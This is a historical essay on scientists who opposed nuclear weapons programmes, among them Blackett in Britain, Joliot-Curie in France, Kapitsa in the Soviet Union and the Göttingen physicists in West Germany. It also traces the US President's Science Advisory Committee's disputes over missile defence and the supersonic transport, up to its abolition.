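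In November Blackett sent the government a memorandum against a British bomb. He argued that making bombs would leave Britain less secure in the long run, and that the country should publicly renounce them and open its atomic plants to United Nations inspectors. *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Patrick Maynard Stuart Blackett* (Alton, Weiskittel and Latham-Jackson, 1979) quotes a letter in which one reader of a draft warned him that it was "unduly provocative" and that he would more likely "effect a sale" if he watered it down. Attlee dismissed the memorandum as a layman's view of political and military problems, although Blackett had spent the war advising the Admiralty on how to fight U-boats.

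Blackett kept lobbying Attlee, telling him in October 1946 that a visit to America had changed Blackett's mind about what international control could achieve. The next month he sent Attlee a paper on what Britain should do if the UN talks failed. The physicist Nevill Mott thought Blackett's new views "absolutely disastrous". According to the Royal Society's *Correspondence with Clement Attlee*, Attlee met Blackett, who described the interview as friendly when he sent copies of the paper to the ministers Stafford Cripps and John Strachey. In December Blackett asked for another meeting, and he got one in mid-February 1947.

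On 8 January, five weeks before Blackett saw Attlee, a committee of six ministers had met once, in secret, and ordered research and development on atomic weapons. Neither Cripps nor Strachey was there. *What's the Context?* (2022), by historians in the British government, calls it "no coincidence" that the spending ministers were absent, since the country could not afford the programme. Cripps and the chancellor, Hugh Dalton, had already objected to the cost of a uranium plant the previous autumn. Blackett had plenty of access to Attlee, but by the time they met the prime minister had already made up his mind, and Blackett almost certainly did not know about the January decision.

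Ministers had serious reasons for wanting a British bomb. The US Congress had cut Britain off from atomic information in August 1946, NATO was still more than two years away, and relations with Moscow were getting worse, so Britain could be sure of an atomic deterrent only if it made its own. Pride mattered too. Michael Perrin, an official who heard the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, recalled him wanting a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* concludes that the British bomb has always been at least as much a political weapon as a military one. Attlee's government hid the project's £100 million budget from Parliament so well that Winston Churchill was amazed to find it on returning to office in 1951. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

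Attlee dissolved the whole advisory committee in January 1948, so Blackett's removal from it was not a personal punishment. Its nuclear physics subcommittee survived under the Ministry of Supply, with Blackett as vice-chairman, but he returned his atomic energy papers in April 1949. He continued to advise on other areas of defence. He chaired the RAF's Aircraft Research Committee, which in 1948 urged an immediate start on supersonic research aircraft. He resigned in 1950, but officials asked him back in September 1951, and he sat on a guided weapons committee until late 1952. The government shut Blackett out of decisions about the bomb, but accounts that describe him as shut out of defence advice are too strong.

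It did so even though Blackett had made his objections public. In 1948, the year he won the Nobel Prize in Physics, he published *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*. He pointed out that more than a million tons of ordinary bombs had not decisively broken Germany, and doubted that a modest stock of atomic bombs would defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union. He also argued that the United States had bombed Hiroshima less to end the war than to open a diplomatic contest with Moscow. The American physicist Louis Ridenour accused him of letting his politics warp his reasoning and of suppressing facts. William Fowler, in a review published by Caltech, warned Americans not to dismiss the analysis as the Soviet line. Nye's standard biography, *Blackett* (2004), recounts that critics denounced him as a Stalinist apologist, that the FBI watched him, and that George Orwell put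 him on a list of fellow travellers.

British intelligence kept a 1,152-page file on Blackett. *Red Witch and Pink Scientists*, a historian's essay on the file, quotes an MI5 officer's opinion that he was brilliant but suffered from "a form of megalomania". In 1956 MI5 listed nine scientists, including Blackett, as of "probable security interest". None of the nine is known to have committed treason.

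Blackett's politics probably made his exclusion easier to justify, but they don't explain it well, because Attlee had known about them in 1945. Henry Tizard, who had championed radar and chaired the government's Defence Research Policy Committee, also came to oppose a British bomb, and no one suspected him of Communism. Blackett had urged Attlee to make him deputy chairman of the atomic committee. In 1949 Tizard argued that Britain should leave the weapon to the Americans. He lost the argument as completely as Blackett had, but kept his post until he retired in 1952. Suspicion may have affected how much Blackett heard about the bomb, but it made little difference to whether Britain built one.

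### Blackett's second government and his return to the first

Blackett found a more receptive government in India. At a lunch in January 1947, the month Britain decided to build the bomb, Jawaharlal Nehru asked him how long it would take to put India's armed forces under Indian command and supply them from Indian factories. Blackett said eighteen months, provided that India prepared only for war with neighbours of similar strength, not with a great power. In September 1948 he gave the defence minister a report on the scientific needs of the Indian forces. Anderson (1999), in *Patrick Blackett in India*, found that Blackett argued for some weapons and against others, helped to close deals, and was a regular guest of the chiefs of staff. He continued to discuss nuclear weapons with Nehru and with Homi Bhabha, who ran the atomic programme. Blackett made his last visit in 1971, and India tested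 a nuclear device in 1974.

In Britain, Blackett's reputation recovered faster than his influence. A reviewer in The Spectator (1956) wrote that he had emerged from "political ignominy", now that many people accepted his view that atomic weapons on both sides had produced a stalemate. According to the reference entry *Blackett, Patrick*, scientists and politicians praised his *Studies of War* (1962), which made much the same argument as his earlier books. He also belonged to a group of scientists who had been planning technology policy with Labour's leaders since 1956. After Labour won the October 1964 election, Harold Wilson's government set up the Ministry of Technology that the group had proposed, and Blackett became its adviser. A year later he was president of the Royal Society.

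So it took him almost seventeen years after the atomic committee was dissolved to get a post at the centre of government, and that post dealt with computers and industry. Labour's manifesto had suggested that the party might cancel Polaris, the American submarine missile that would carry British warheads, but that same autumn Wilson persuaded his cabinet to go ahead with it, and Britain still has nuclear weapons.

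Edgerton (2005), in *Blackett*, a review of Nye's biography, agrees with her that Blackett risked a great deal by taking unpopular positions, but wonders how less sympathetic biographers would have portrayed him. They might point out that the hydrogen bomb weakened his claim that air attack could not be decisive. They might also ask whether he was as rigorous in judging Soviet intentions, which he trusted, as he was in his calculations.

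### France: Joliot-Curie's public refusal

Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who shared the 1935 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his wife Irène, became the first High Commissioner of France's new Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, with charge of its scientific work. Blackett never got a comparable post in Britain. Joliot-Curie had joined the Communist Party during the German occupation and was open about his membership. In December 1948 his team started France's first reactor. France had no bomb programme and had told the United Nations that its atomic aims were peaceful.

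In the spring of 1950, Frédéric Joliot-Curie launched the Stockholm Appeal, an international petition to ban atomic weapons. At a Communist Party congress in April, he declared that progressive scientists would never give their science for a war against the Soviet Union. The prime minister, Georges Bidault, dismissed him on 28 April, citing his public statements and his acceptance of the congress's resolutions. Irène Joliot-Curie, one of the commissioners, lost her seat when her term ended soon afterwards.

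Joliot-Curie clearly lost his post because of his objection. Bidault said so, and Joliot-Curie had already kept the job for four years as an open Communist, including three after the party left the government. The wording of his objection gave Bidault a strong case. France had joined NATO the year before, and in March a London court had convicted Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British project, of passing atomic secrets to Moscow. Now the head of the French atomic agency had promised to withhold his science in a war against the Soviet Union, the country NATO existed to deter. He had not ruled out making weapons for use against other countries. A refusal to build any bomb would have been harder to dismiss as loyalty to a foreign state.

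The government replaced him in 1951 with Francis Perrin, a physicist and socialist who also disliked the idea of a French bomb. Perrin kept quiet about this in public and stayed in the post until 1970. In 1952 the National Assembly approved a five-year plan for reactors that could produce plutonium, and voted down a Communist amendment to bar military use. Pierre Mendès France's government took up weapons studies in December 1954, and the Suez crisis of 1956 convinced more politicians that France couldn't rely on the United States. In April 1958 the prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960.

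Joliot-Curie might have delayed the plutonium plan if he had stayed, but a minister who wanted it could have dismissed him in 1952 instead. Perrin's nineteen years in the post are better evidence of what staying could achieve. The officials and soldiers who wanted a bomb worked around him, and he remained in charge of a commission that was building the weapon. Joliot-Curie kept his chair at the Collège de France and led the international peace movement until his death in August 1958, but he never regained a government post.

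### The Soviet Union: Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

Pyotr Kapitsa could not publish a book against the Soviet bomb or address a congress about it, so he wrote letters. He had worked in Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford for thirteen years when the Soviet government stopped him from leaving after a visit home in 1934. It then built him an institute in Moscow. He wrote to Stalin and other leaders dozens of times, often bluntly. His private appeals had worked before, when they helped to get the physicist Lev Landau out of prison in 1939.

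In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of a Special Committee to build the bomb. Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, were the committee's only physicists. Kapitsa complained to Stalin in October, and on 25 November he wrote asking to leave. He said that Beria had the conductor's baton but could not read the score, and that scientists deserved more authority. He also thought copying the Americans would be too expensive and slow, and wanted Soviet scientists to find a cheaper route. He asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. Stalin let him go in December.

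On balance, Kapitsa left the project in 1945 because of Beria and the way Beria ran it, though many people later took his departure for a moral refusal. His November letter doesn't support that reading, because in it he explained how to build the bomb better. Other evidence suggests that he still disliked the weapon. In the same period he compared talking about atomic energy in terms of the bomb to talking about electricity in terms of the electric chair, and Nikita Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that Kapitsa had declined to work on military subjects in the 1950s. But in 1950, while in disgrace, Kapitsa proposed to the leadership a powerful energy beam to defend against bombers. If he had a settled objection to military work, the evidence for it dates from after he left the project.

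Kapitsa's advice on the bomb was probably wrong in the short term. Soviet spies had supplied detailed American plans, which Kurchatov had seen and Kapitsa probably hadn't, and copying the American plutonium bomb gave Stalin a working weapon by August 1949. Kapitsa was arguing about a programme without knowing its most important secret, as Blackett had done in February 1947.

In August 1946 Stalin removed Kapitsa as director of his institute and as head of the Soviet oxygen industry. The official grounds were failures in his methods for producing oxygen, which rival engineers had been complaining about. The dispute was real, but Beria had good reason to encourage it, and the new director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, turned the institute over to atomic work. According to one general, Beria wanted to arrest Kapitsa, but Stalin told him to leave Kapitsa alone. Kapitsa spent the next years experimenting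 in his laboratory at his country house. Stalin died in March 1953, his successors arrested Beria in June, and Kapitsa got his institute back in January 1955.

### West Germany: the eighteen physicists of 1957

The West German physicists objected to equipping their country's army to fire nuclear weapons, a narrower step than building a national bomb. In October 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had promised his allies that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, a condition of its entry into NATO. He had not promised that its army would do without them. In 1956 his government began planning to equip the new army, the Bundeswehr, to fire tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield.

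Members of the nuclear physics group of the government's atomic commission, among them Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, first took their objections privately to the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss. The University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”* describes how they gave up on these talks when Adenauer publicly called tactical nuclear weapons little more than a development of artillery on 5 April 1957. On 12 April, eighteen scientists published a declaration drafted mainly by Weizsäcker.

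The text, in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, begins with the facts that a tactical bomb had about the effect of the one that destroyed Hiroshima and that a single hydrogen bomb could make an area the size of the Ruhr uninhabitable for a long time. The signers conceded that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, but did not trust it to do so in the long run. They declined to advise the great powers, but thought that a small country like theirs would be safest if it voluntarily gave up nuclear weapons of every kind. They wrote that none of them would be willing to work on the production, testing or use of such weapons, but that they wanted to go on working on peaceful atomic energy.

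The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) reported that Adenauer hurried to a party meeting to say that the scientists were meddling in things they didn't understand, and that it was a pity they hadn't come to him first. An election was due in September. On 17 April he received five of the signers in Bonn, and the two sides issued a joint statement confirming that West Germany would make no nuclear weapons. The government therefore had no reason to ask the physicists for help with them. Adenauer had agreed with the pledge without conceding anything on arming the Bundeswehr. His party won an absolute majority in the election.

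In March 1958 the Bundestag voted to equip the Bundeswehr with the most modern weapons, which was understood to include nuclear-capable ones. The Göttingen declaration had helped inspire a national protest movement, Fight Nuclear Death, but the Constitutional Court stopped the regional referendums that the movement's Social Democratic supporters had planned. German units then received rockets and aircraft that could deliver American nuclear warheads. American troops kept custody of the warheads, and only the American president could release them. German pilots were still training to carry American nuclear bombs in the 2020s.

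The declaration went further than the 1954 promise. Adenauer had renounced manufacture on German soil, whereas the physicists asked him to renounce possession and refused to work on nuclear weapons anywhere. Their refusal could have mattered, because in November 1957 Strauss agreed with his French and Italian counterparts to develop nuclear weapons jointly. The plan could have got round the 1954 promise by putting production in France, and German physicists would have been useful to it. It collapsed before the physicists' pledge was tested, because Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in June 1958, wanted an exclusively French bomb.

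Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, found that moral responsibility was only one of the signers' many motives, along with strategy and science policy, though they are usually described as driven by conscience. Lorenz treats the declaration partly as public relations for nuclear physics. Several signers, including Hahn, Weizsäcker and Werner Heisenberg, had belonged to the wartime German uranium project, and all of them wanted public support for reactors. Lorenz also calls the eighteen "a blocked elite", without representation in the government to match their standing. Heisenberg fits this description well. The research council through which he had hoped to advise Adenauer lasted only two years before it merged into a larger body in 1951, and in 1955 the government chose Karlsruhe over Munich, his preferred site, for its first big reactor centre.

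If Lorenz is right, the protest did not reduce these men's influence, because they had failed to gain much beforehand. "Blocked" is slightly too strong for scientists who sat on the atomic commission and could meet the defence minister, but it fits what they achieved there. By Lorenz's account, all eighteen mostly benefited from the protest, gaining prominence and reputation, and the declaration was Weizsäcker's turning point from an ordinary professorship to worldwide standing. A motive of self-interest doesn't make the warnings about fallout false, but it does make the declaration weak evidence that scientists will give up something valuable to oppose a weapon, since nobody was asking these eighteen to build one.

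### Suspicion, replaceability and recovery

| Objector | Suspected Communist ties beforehand | Who could do the work instead | What they lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackett | Yes | British veterans of Los Alamos | His say in atomic policy, 1947–49 | Adviser on civilian technology, October 1964 |
| Joliot-Curie | Open party member | Perrin and the commission's staff | His post as High Commissioner, April 1950 | None before his death in 1958 |
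| Kapitsa | Not an issue | Kurchatov and Aleksandrov | His place on the project, December 1945, and his institute, August 1946 | Institute, January 1955 |
| The eighteen | No | Few Germans, but the United States supplied the warheads | Nothing substantial | Not needed |

Communist ties made punishment more likely, but they were rarely the only cause. Tizard and Perrin had reservations about the bomb similar to those of Blackett and Joliot-Curie, but they had no such ties and kept their posts. They also kept their views out of the newspapers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of politics from the effect of publicity. The West German case is weak evidence that politics mattered. Those scientists objected publicly but took care to praise the freedom that the West was defending against Communism, and Adenauer scolded them for a few days and then invited them to talk. Kapitsa kept his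 criticism private and served a Communist state. He was punished anyway, after insulting Beria, the most dangerous man in the government after Stalin.

Britain, France and the Soviet Union each built a bomb without needing the scientist who had objected. William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design of the British weapon, and Kurchatov was already running the Soviet project when Kapitsa left. The German refusal would have been the hardest to work around, because the signers had refused together and included most of the country's leading nuclear physicists. But the Bundeswehr didn't need German warheads while it could train with American ones. A collective refusal works on a government only if it has no other supplier, and West Germany could rely on the United States, which had the world's largest nuclear stockpile.

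Blackett and Kapitsa both regained official standing after a change of leadership, without recanting. Labour took Blackett back after thirteen years in opposition, and Kapitsa had to wait for Stalin's death and Beria's fall. Neither regained a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. Joliot-Curie died two months after de Gaulle returned to power, and de Gaulle, who wanted the bomb more than his predecessors had, seems very unlikely to have given him a post.

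## The President's Science Advisory Committee and its abolition, 1957 to 1976

By the end of 1957 Rabi and Bethe, two American opponents of the hydrogen bomb, were advising President Eisenhower on nuclear weapons as members of the President's Science Advisory Committee. The committee probably had more say over American weapons than any panel of outside scientists before or since. President Nixon abolished it in 1973, after several past and present members had publicly opposed two of his projects, a missile defence system and a supersonic airliner. By then Congress had cancelled the airliner, and a treaty with the Soviet Union had limited the missile defence to two sites, which complicates the story scientists often tell of simple punishment for dissent.

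### Why Eisenhower listened

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and many Americans feared their country had fallen behind. Within weeks Eisenhower moved Truman's little-used Science Advisory Committee into the White House. He made James Killian, the president of MIT, its chairman and his full-time science adviser. According to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, the eighteen members served four-year terms, met in Washington for two days a month, and supervised panels that included several hundred more scientists.

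Killian and his successor, the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky, could see Eisenhower easily and attended meetings of the National Security Council. In *Presidential Science Advice*, a memo for President Ford's staff, Simmons (1975) explained why the arrangement worked. Most of the early members had worked together during the war, either at Los Alamos or at the MIT laboratory that developed radar, and they knew one another's weaknesses. They broadly agreed with Eisenhower on missiles and arms control, and their fame reassured a public that Sputnik had frightened. They also had little competition. In his memoir *In War and Peace*, Stever (2002), an engineer who became science adviser to Nixon and Ford, called them "virtually the only forces on national security in the White House".

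A president has good reason to want advisers like these. As the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel (1974) argued in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, information reaches the top of a government through layers of officials, any of whom can leave things out. Professors with secure jobs don't depend on those officials, and they often hear about a project's problems directly from the people working on it.

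The committee's best-known effect was on nuclear testing. Eisenhower wanted to stop the tests if the United States could detect Soviet cheating. In March 1958 a working group under Bethe reported on whether a halt was technically feasible, and Bethe (1958) told Killian in the covering letter that all its members agreed with the report, including those from the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. Explosions in the air are much easier to detect than small underground ones, because they scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect, while a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on their instruments.

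In 1959 the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission pressed Eisenhower to resume testing, which would have ended the talks with Moscow. Kistiakowsky (1974) recalled in *Presidential Science Advising* that a committee study persuaded Eisenhower that the case for resuming was weak, so the talks went on. Eisenhower also proposed allowing only underground tests that released no radioactivity. Simmons traced this proposal to the work of Bethe's panel, and the 1963 treaty did roughly what it called for. Kennedy's negotiators and fear after the Cuban missile crisis deserve much of the credit for the treaty, but without the 1959 study there might have been no talks to revive.

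The committee also helped to create NASA, and in 1960 it gave Eisenhower a workable plan for reconnaissance satellites after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In 1962 one of its members, Richard Garwin, circulated the magazine articles that became Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and urged a study of pesticides. Kennedy published the resulting report the next year and asked government departments to carry out its recommendations. Even in these years the committee sometimes lost. Most of its members opposed a crash programme to put people on the moon, but Kennedy approved one in 1961 with little input from them.

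### The missile defence meeting of 1967

The Army had wanted to deploy a defence against nuclear missiles since 1957. Eisenhower refused after consulting the committee, because the technology wasn't good enough. Kennedy attacked him for this in the 1960 campaign, then also refused after talking to his own advisers. By late 1966 the pressure to deploy was much stronger, because the Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow, China had tested a nuclear bomb, and the Senate had voted money for an American system that the administration hadn't asked for.

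Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought that a large missile defense system would be a mistake. On 4 January 1967 he arranged for President Johnson to hear from every past and present science adviser and Pentagon director of research. According to the White House minutes, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), McNamara offered three options: do nothing, build a "thin" system for about $4.2 billion, or defend 25 cities, which he thought would really cost $40 billion over ten years. The thin system would stop a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch and partly protect American missiles in their silos.

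General Earle Wheeler, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for defending the 25 cities. He conceded the system couldn't stop every warhead, but said it would save many lives, make Soviet leaders more cautious in a crisis and deny them the ability to strike first. The scientists replied that the Soviets would build more missiles to get through. Herbert York, the first Pentagon research director, thought more American lives would then be at risk than if the country had built no defense.

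On the thin system the scientists were less united, as the minutes show.

| Adviser | Large system against the Soviets | Thin system |
|---|---|---|
| Killian | Against, as "extremely dangerous" | Saw no need for it, but thought it the most sensible choice if politics required something |
| Kistiakowsky | Against | Against, because the pressure to expand it would be irresistible |
| Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's adviser | Against | Saw no need for it against China |
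| Donald Hornig, Johnson's adviser | Against | Inclined to support a smaller, slower version if it would help talks with Moscow |
| York | Against | Wanted to do nothing for the time being |
| Harold Brown and John Foster, research directors after York | No view recorded | No view recorded |

Johnson summed up by observing that the scientists said no, but that if the country built anything, it should be the thin system, which might help negotiations. McNamara agreed that it might, but warned that "once you start you are pregnant".

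On 14 September Richard Nixon, preparing to run for president, threatened to make missile defence an election issue, as Kennedy had done. Four days later McNamara announced the thin system, later called Sentinel, in a speech that mostly argued against going any further. In support, he named all seven scientists and said that they had unanimously advised against a system to protect the population from a Soviet attack. He did not mention that most of them had also seen no need for Sentinel. His statement was accurate about the five who had spoken, but a listener would naturally have taken it to mean that the country's best experts had approved the compromise.

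Johnson had arguments on his side. China had exploded its first hydrogen bomb that June, and nobody knew then that it would not have missiles that could reach America until about 1981. Two of the scientists had also told him that a thin system might help him bargain. Johnson had heard the advice in full and was entitled to reject it, but McNamara then used the advisers' reputations to defend a decision that most of them had opposed.

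### From the White House to the Senate

Until the announcement, Wiesner had kept his opposition largely inside the government. He told the journalist Elinor Langer in a 1971 interview, *Presidential Advisors*, that he then gave up trying to persuade anyone in the government and began to oppose the system publicly. In March 1968 Bethe and Garwin, an IBM physicist who had drawn up the design for the 1952 Mike test, published an article in Scientific American explaining why the system wouldn't work.

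The article described cheap ways for an attacker to defeat the system. A missile can release light balloons and strips of wire along with its warhead. In space, with no air to slow them, these decoys travel on the same path as the warhead, and the defender's radar has difficulty telling them apart. The atmosphere removes the decoys only in the last part of the flight, when the defender has seconds left to fire. The attacker can also explode a warhead at high altitude, leaving a cloud of charged particles that blinds the radar for minutes. Garwin (2022), in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, called the article a public summary of the work he and Bethe had done for the committee's panels.

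The Army had planned to put some of Sentinel's nuclear-armed interceptors near suburbs, and residents objected. Scientists from Argonne National Laboratory helped to organise the opposition around Chicago. President Nixon announced a redesigned system, Safeguard, on 14 March 1969. It used essentially the same equipment but moved the sites away from the cities, and its main task was now to protect America's Minuteman missile silos from a Soviet first strike. Suburban voters probably did more than expert testimony to bring about this change.

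Senator Albert Gore's subcommittee had begun its hearings that month. A year earlier the Senate Armed Services Committee had heard no opponents of missile defence, but Gore called Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York, who all testified against it. Stever quoted a senator who couldn't find one former presidential science adviser in favour of deployment.

The administration's attempts to show that it had scientists on its side went badly. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, told the senators that he had discussed the system with Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had chaired the science committee's panel on strategic weapons. Two days later, Panofsky testified that he had taken no part in the review, that he had talked to Packard for about half an hour after "we happened to accidentally meet at the airport", and that he thought the decision unwise. Packard later sent the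 senators a longer list of people the Pentagon had consulted. It included the President's Science Advisory Committee, but a follow-up question revealed that the consultation took place three days after Nixon announced the system.

The committee's members almost unanimously opposed Safeguard, and the administration asked them to keep their opposition confidential. It made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to testify in favour of a limited deployment. After hearing MacDonald, Gore remarked that his conclusions were very similar to those of Hornig, who had just testified against deployment.

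In 1970 Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, told the senators that he had asked a group of Safeguard's supporters and opponents to put politics aside and judge whether the equipment would do the Pentagon's job, and that the group had concluded it would. Two members, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, wrote to Gore to deny that the group had endorsed the system. Goldberger then testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense however you looked at it. The group's report, which the Pentagon released in July, showed that the members thought there were cheaper ways to defend Minuteman and couldn't agree about defence against China.

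An official can describe confidential advice however he likes, as long as the adviser keeps quiet. If Goldberger and Drell had kept quiet out of loyalty, they would have helped persuade Congress to fund something they thought useless. Primack and von Hippel concluded in *Toward an Open Advisory System* that urging advisers to be braver would not be enough, because the problem was the system's secrecy. They welcomed the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which opened many advisory committees' meetings and papers to the public, with exceptions for classified matters.

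The opponents' evidence also had problems. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused some of them of badly overestimating how many Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack without a defence, and in 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America largely sided with him. The Federation of American Scientists, chaired by Goldberger, replied in *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) that most of the senior people with long experience of government weapons had opposed the system. That was true, but it was an argument from authority. Wohlstetter was probably right about the arithmetic, but even if the missiles were vulnerable, Safeguard was not a good way to protect them, as the Pentagon's own group had found.

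### The vote and the treaty

On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. The amendment failed, but after so close a vote no one in the Pentagon could expect Congress to pay for a defence of the whole country. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The United States finished its only site, in North Dakota, in 1975, and Congress voted to close it that autumn.

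Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, believed that they got the treaty because they had won the vote. Soviet leaders had refused to discuss limits on defences in 1967, and Kissinger doubted that they would have made concessions to stop a system the Americans had already abandoned. Killian and Hornig had made a similar point to Johnson. On this view, the public dissenters nearly defeated the policy they wanted.

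The bargaining argument is partly right, but it doesn't explain why Nixon was content to bargain away nearly all of the system. By 1971 he had good reason to think Congress wouldn't let him build much of it. The treaty probably depended on both Congress having funded a programme and the Senate being reluctant to fund more. Wiesner told Langer that the opponents had held the system to "a modest waste of money", a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50. The final bill was nearer six billion, still far below 40.

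### The supersonic transport

Garwin's case was more awkward than those of the former advisers because he was still on the committee when he publicly opposed the supersonic transport, or SST. Kennedy had announced the project in June 1963. Britain and France were already building Concorde, and according to *Advice and Dissent*, by Primack and von Hippel, Pan American's options on six Concordes had helped to alarm officials in Washington. The American airliner was to carry more passengers than Concorde and fly at nearly three times the speed of sound, and the government was to pay most of the development cost.

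The airliner would also have been extremely loud. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist who campaigned against the project, collected the results of government tests in which military jets had flown over American cities. The government had paid about $600 in damages per million person-booms, where a person-boom is one person exposed to one sonic boom. At that rate, 400 airliners each flying 10,000 miles a day at supersonic speed, with a boom 50 miles wide over country with 60 people per square mile, would cause about 4.4 trillion person-booms and $2.6 billion of damage a year. The National Bureau of Standards counted more people under the test flights and got $222 per million, which still comes to almost $1 billion a year. So the airliner could realistically fly at full speed only over the oceans, and airlines would buy far fewer of them.

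In early 1969 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, who had signed the majority annex against the hydrogen bomb, asked Garwin to lead a review of the supersonic airliner. Garwin's panel finished its report on 30 March, rejecting the airliner on economic and environmental grounds and recommending that the government stop paying for it. Nixon announced in September that the project would go ahead, and the White House kept the report secret.

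When Representative Henry Reuss asked about the report, DuBridge replied in April 1970 that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the programme. That spring Garwin testified to Congress against the airliner. He argued from public information, without revealing the report, and told one committee that an SST taking off would make as much noise as fifty jumbo jets. His testimony helped the project's opponents, who already included environmental groups, economists and Senator William Proxmire. In March 1971 the House voted to end the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 votes to 46.

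Two environmental campaigners had meanwhile sued for the report. In April 1971 an appeals court ruled that the White House science office was subject to the Freedom of Information Act (Environmental Law Reporter, *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David*, 1971). The government released the report in August, five months after the decisive votes, so the report itself can't have changed them, though Garwin could have.

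In his letter releasing the report, Edward David, who had replaced DuBridge as science adviser, pointed out that other reviews had recommended continuing and that Nixon had considered them all. This is a fair defence of Nixon's decision, but it doesn't excuse what DuBridge told Reuss.

Wiesner and Kistiakowsky disagreed about whether Garwin was entitled to testify. Wiesner thought that a full-time White House aide who wanted to fight the president should quit, but that part-time advisers must be free to speak or the country would make worse decisions. Kistiakowsky was stricter. He had testified against missile defence himself, but only eight years after leaving office. He found it hard to see how anyone could give confidential advice, with access to privileged information, and also publicly oppose policies the president had already chosen. Garwin had a reasonable defence, since he had disclosed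 nothing confidential. But a president was bound to wonder whether the next panel chairman would also go public if the president disliked the panel's report.

### The end of the committee

In the autumn of 1972, after Nixon's re-election, the committee's members met to discuss how to improve their relations with the president. Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation, arrived late and met them coming out. "We've been fired," said the physicist Luis Alvarez. David resigned as science adviser in January 1973, and on 26 January Nixon announced that he would also abolish the adviser's staff, the Office of Science and Technology. Its civilian work went to the National Science Foundation and its defence work to the National Security Council and the Pentagon. Congress had sixty days to object and did not. When Stever suggested that the government still needed something like the committee,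 two of Nixon's senior officials told him that would not happen.

Simmons thought the scientists had largely brought this on themselves. He listed several causes, but he thought the greatest in the later years was their readiness to speak out on Vietnam, missile defence and the SST in a way "calculated to drive a President up the wall". Garwin has written only that his SST report may have contributed.

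Stever agreed that public dissent was the immediate reason for the abolition, but called that explanation alone simplistic. He said the committee had been losing influence since 1961, when Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, built up a much larger staff of his own. McNamara did the same at the Pentagon. These staffs took over defence questions, while the committee turned to pollution, food and energy, where science could settle less and politics mattered more. Johnson and his aides then began to distrust the scientists. Wiesner traced that distrust to Johnson's years as vice president, when the committee had opposed both the crewed space programme and the faster version of the SST that he wanted. The Vietnam War made it much worse. Kistiakowsky recalled that in Johnson's last couple of years the science adviser and the committee had "virtually no access to the President".

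Some of the decline was the committee's own doing. *Science Advice in the White House?* (Skolnikoff and Brooks, 1975) looked back on the committee's civilian reports and found that its scientists had foreseen almost every crisis of the 1970s but had got almost nobody to act. The committee's energy report, for example, didn't explain what a shortage would do to the economy or to foreign policy. Both men had inside knowledge of the committee, and Brooks was a member for ten years.

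The dates support Stever on influence. The scientists had argued their case on missile defence mostly in private when they lost it in September 1967, and Wiesner went public because he had lost. So speaking out can't have reduced their influence on the largest weapons question of the decade, because they had already lost it. The dates fit Simmons better on the abolition itself. Johnson distrusted and ignored the committee but let it survive. Nixon distrusted it too, and he also had two public defeats or near-defeats to resent. Stever found that the committee's name was anathema in the White House afterwards. Kissinger also had less need of the committee, because by then he insisted that technical advice on security reach Nixon through him.

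But Nixon abolished the emergency planning office and the space council in the same reorganisation, so retaliation against scientists was not his only motive. Without the testimony of 1969 and 1970, the committee might have lasted a few more years, with little to do on the most contested weapons.

The loss of the committee still mattered. Killian complained to Congress in 1974 that the new arrangement left the president without independent advice on enormously expensive weapons. Ford wanted a science office back in the White House, and in May 1976 he signed a law creating the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stever became its first director. The office now had a secure legal basis, but no lasting committee of outside scientists reported directly to the president again until 1990.

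### How Garwin kept his access

The committee's abolition did little harm to Garwin. On 24 July 1971, while the government was still refusing to release his SST report, he sent David a secret report from a panel advising on spy satellites. The satellites then in use dropped capsules of film to earth, which took days. The panel wanted the government to build a new type that would send its pictures by radio almost at once, and to drop a rival design that scanned film in orbit. In late August, a week or two after the SST report came out, Garwin and Drell briefed Kissinger on the idea. In September Kissinger approved the new satellite and cancelled the other. It went into service in January 1977, and its successors became the main source of American satellite photographs.

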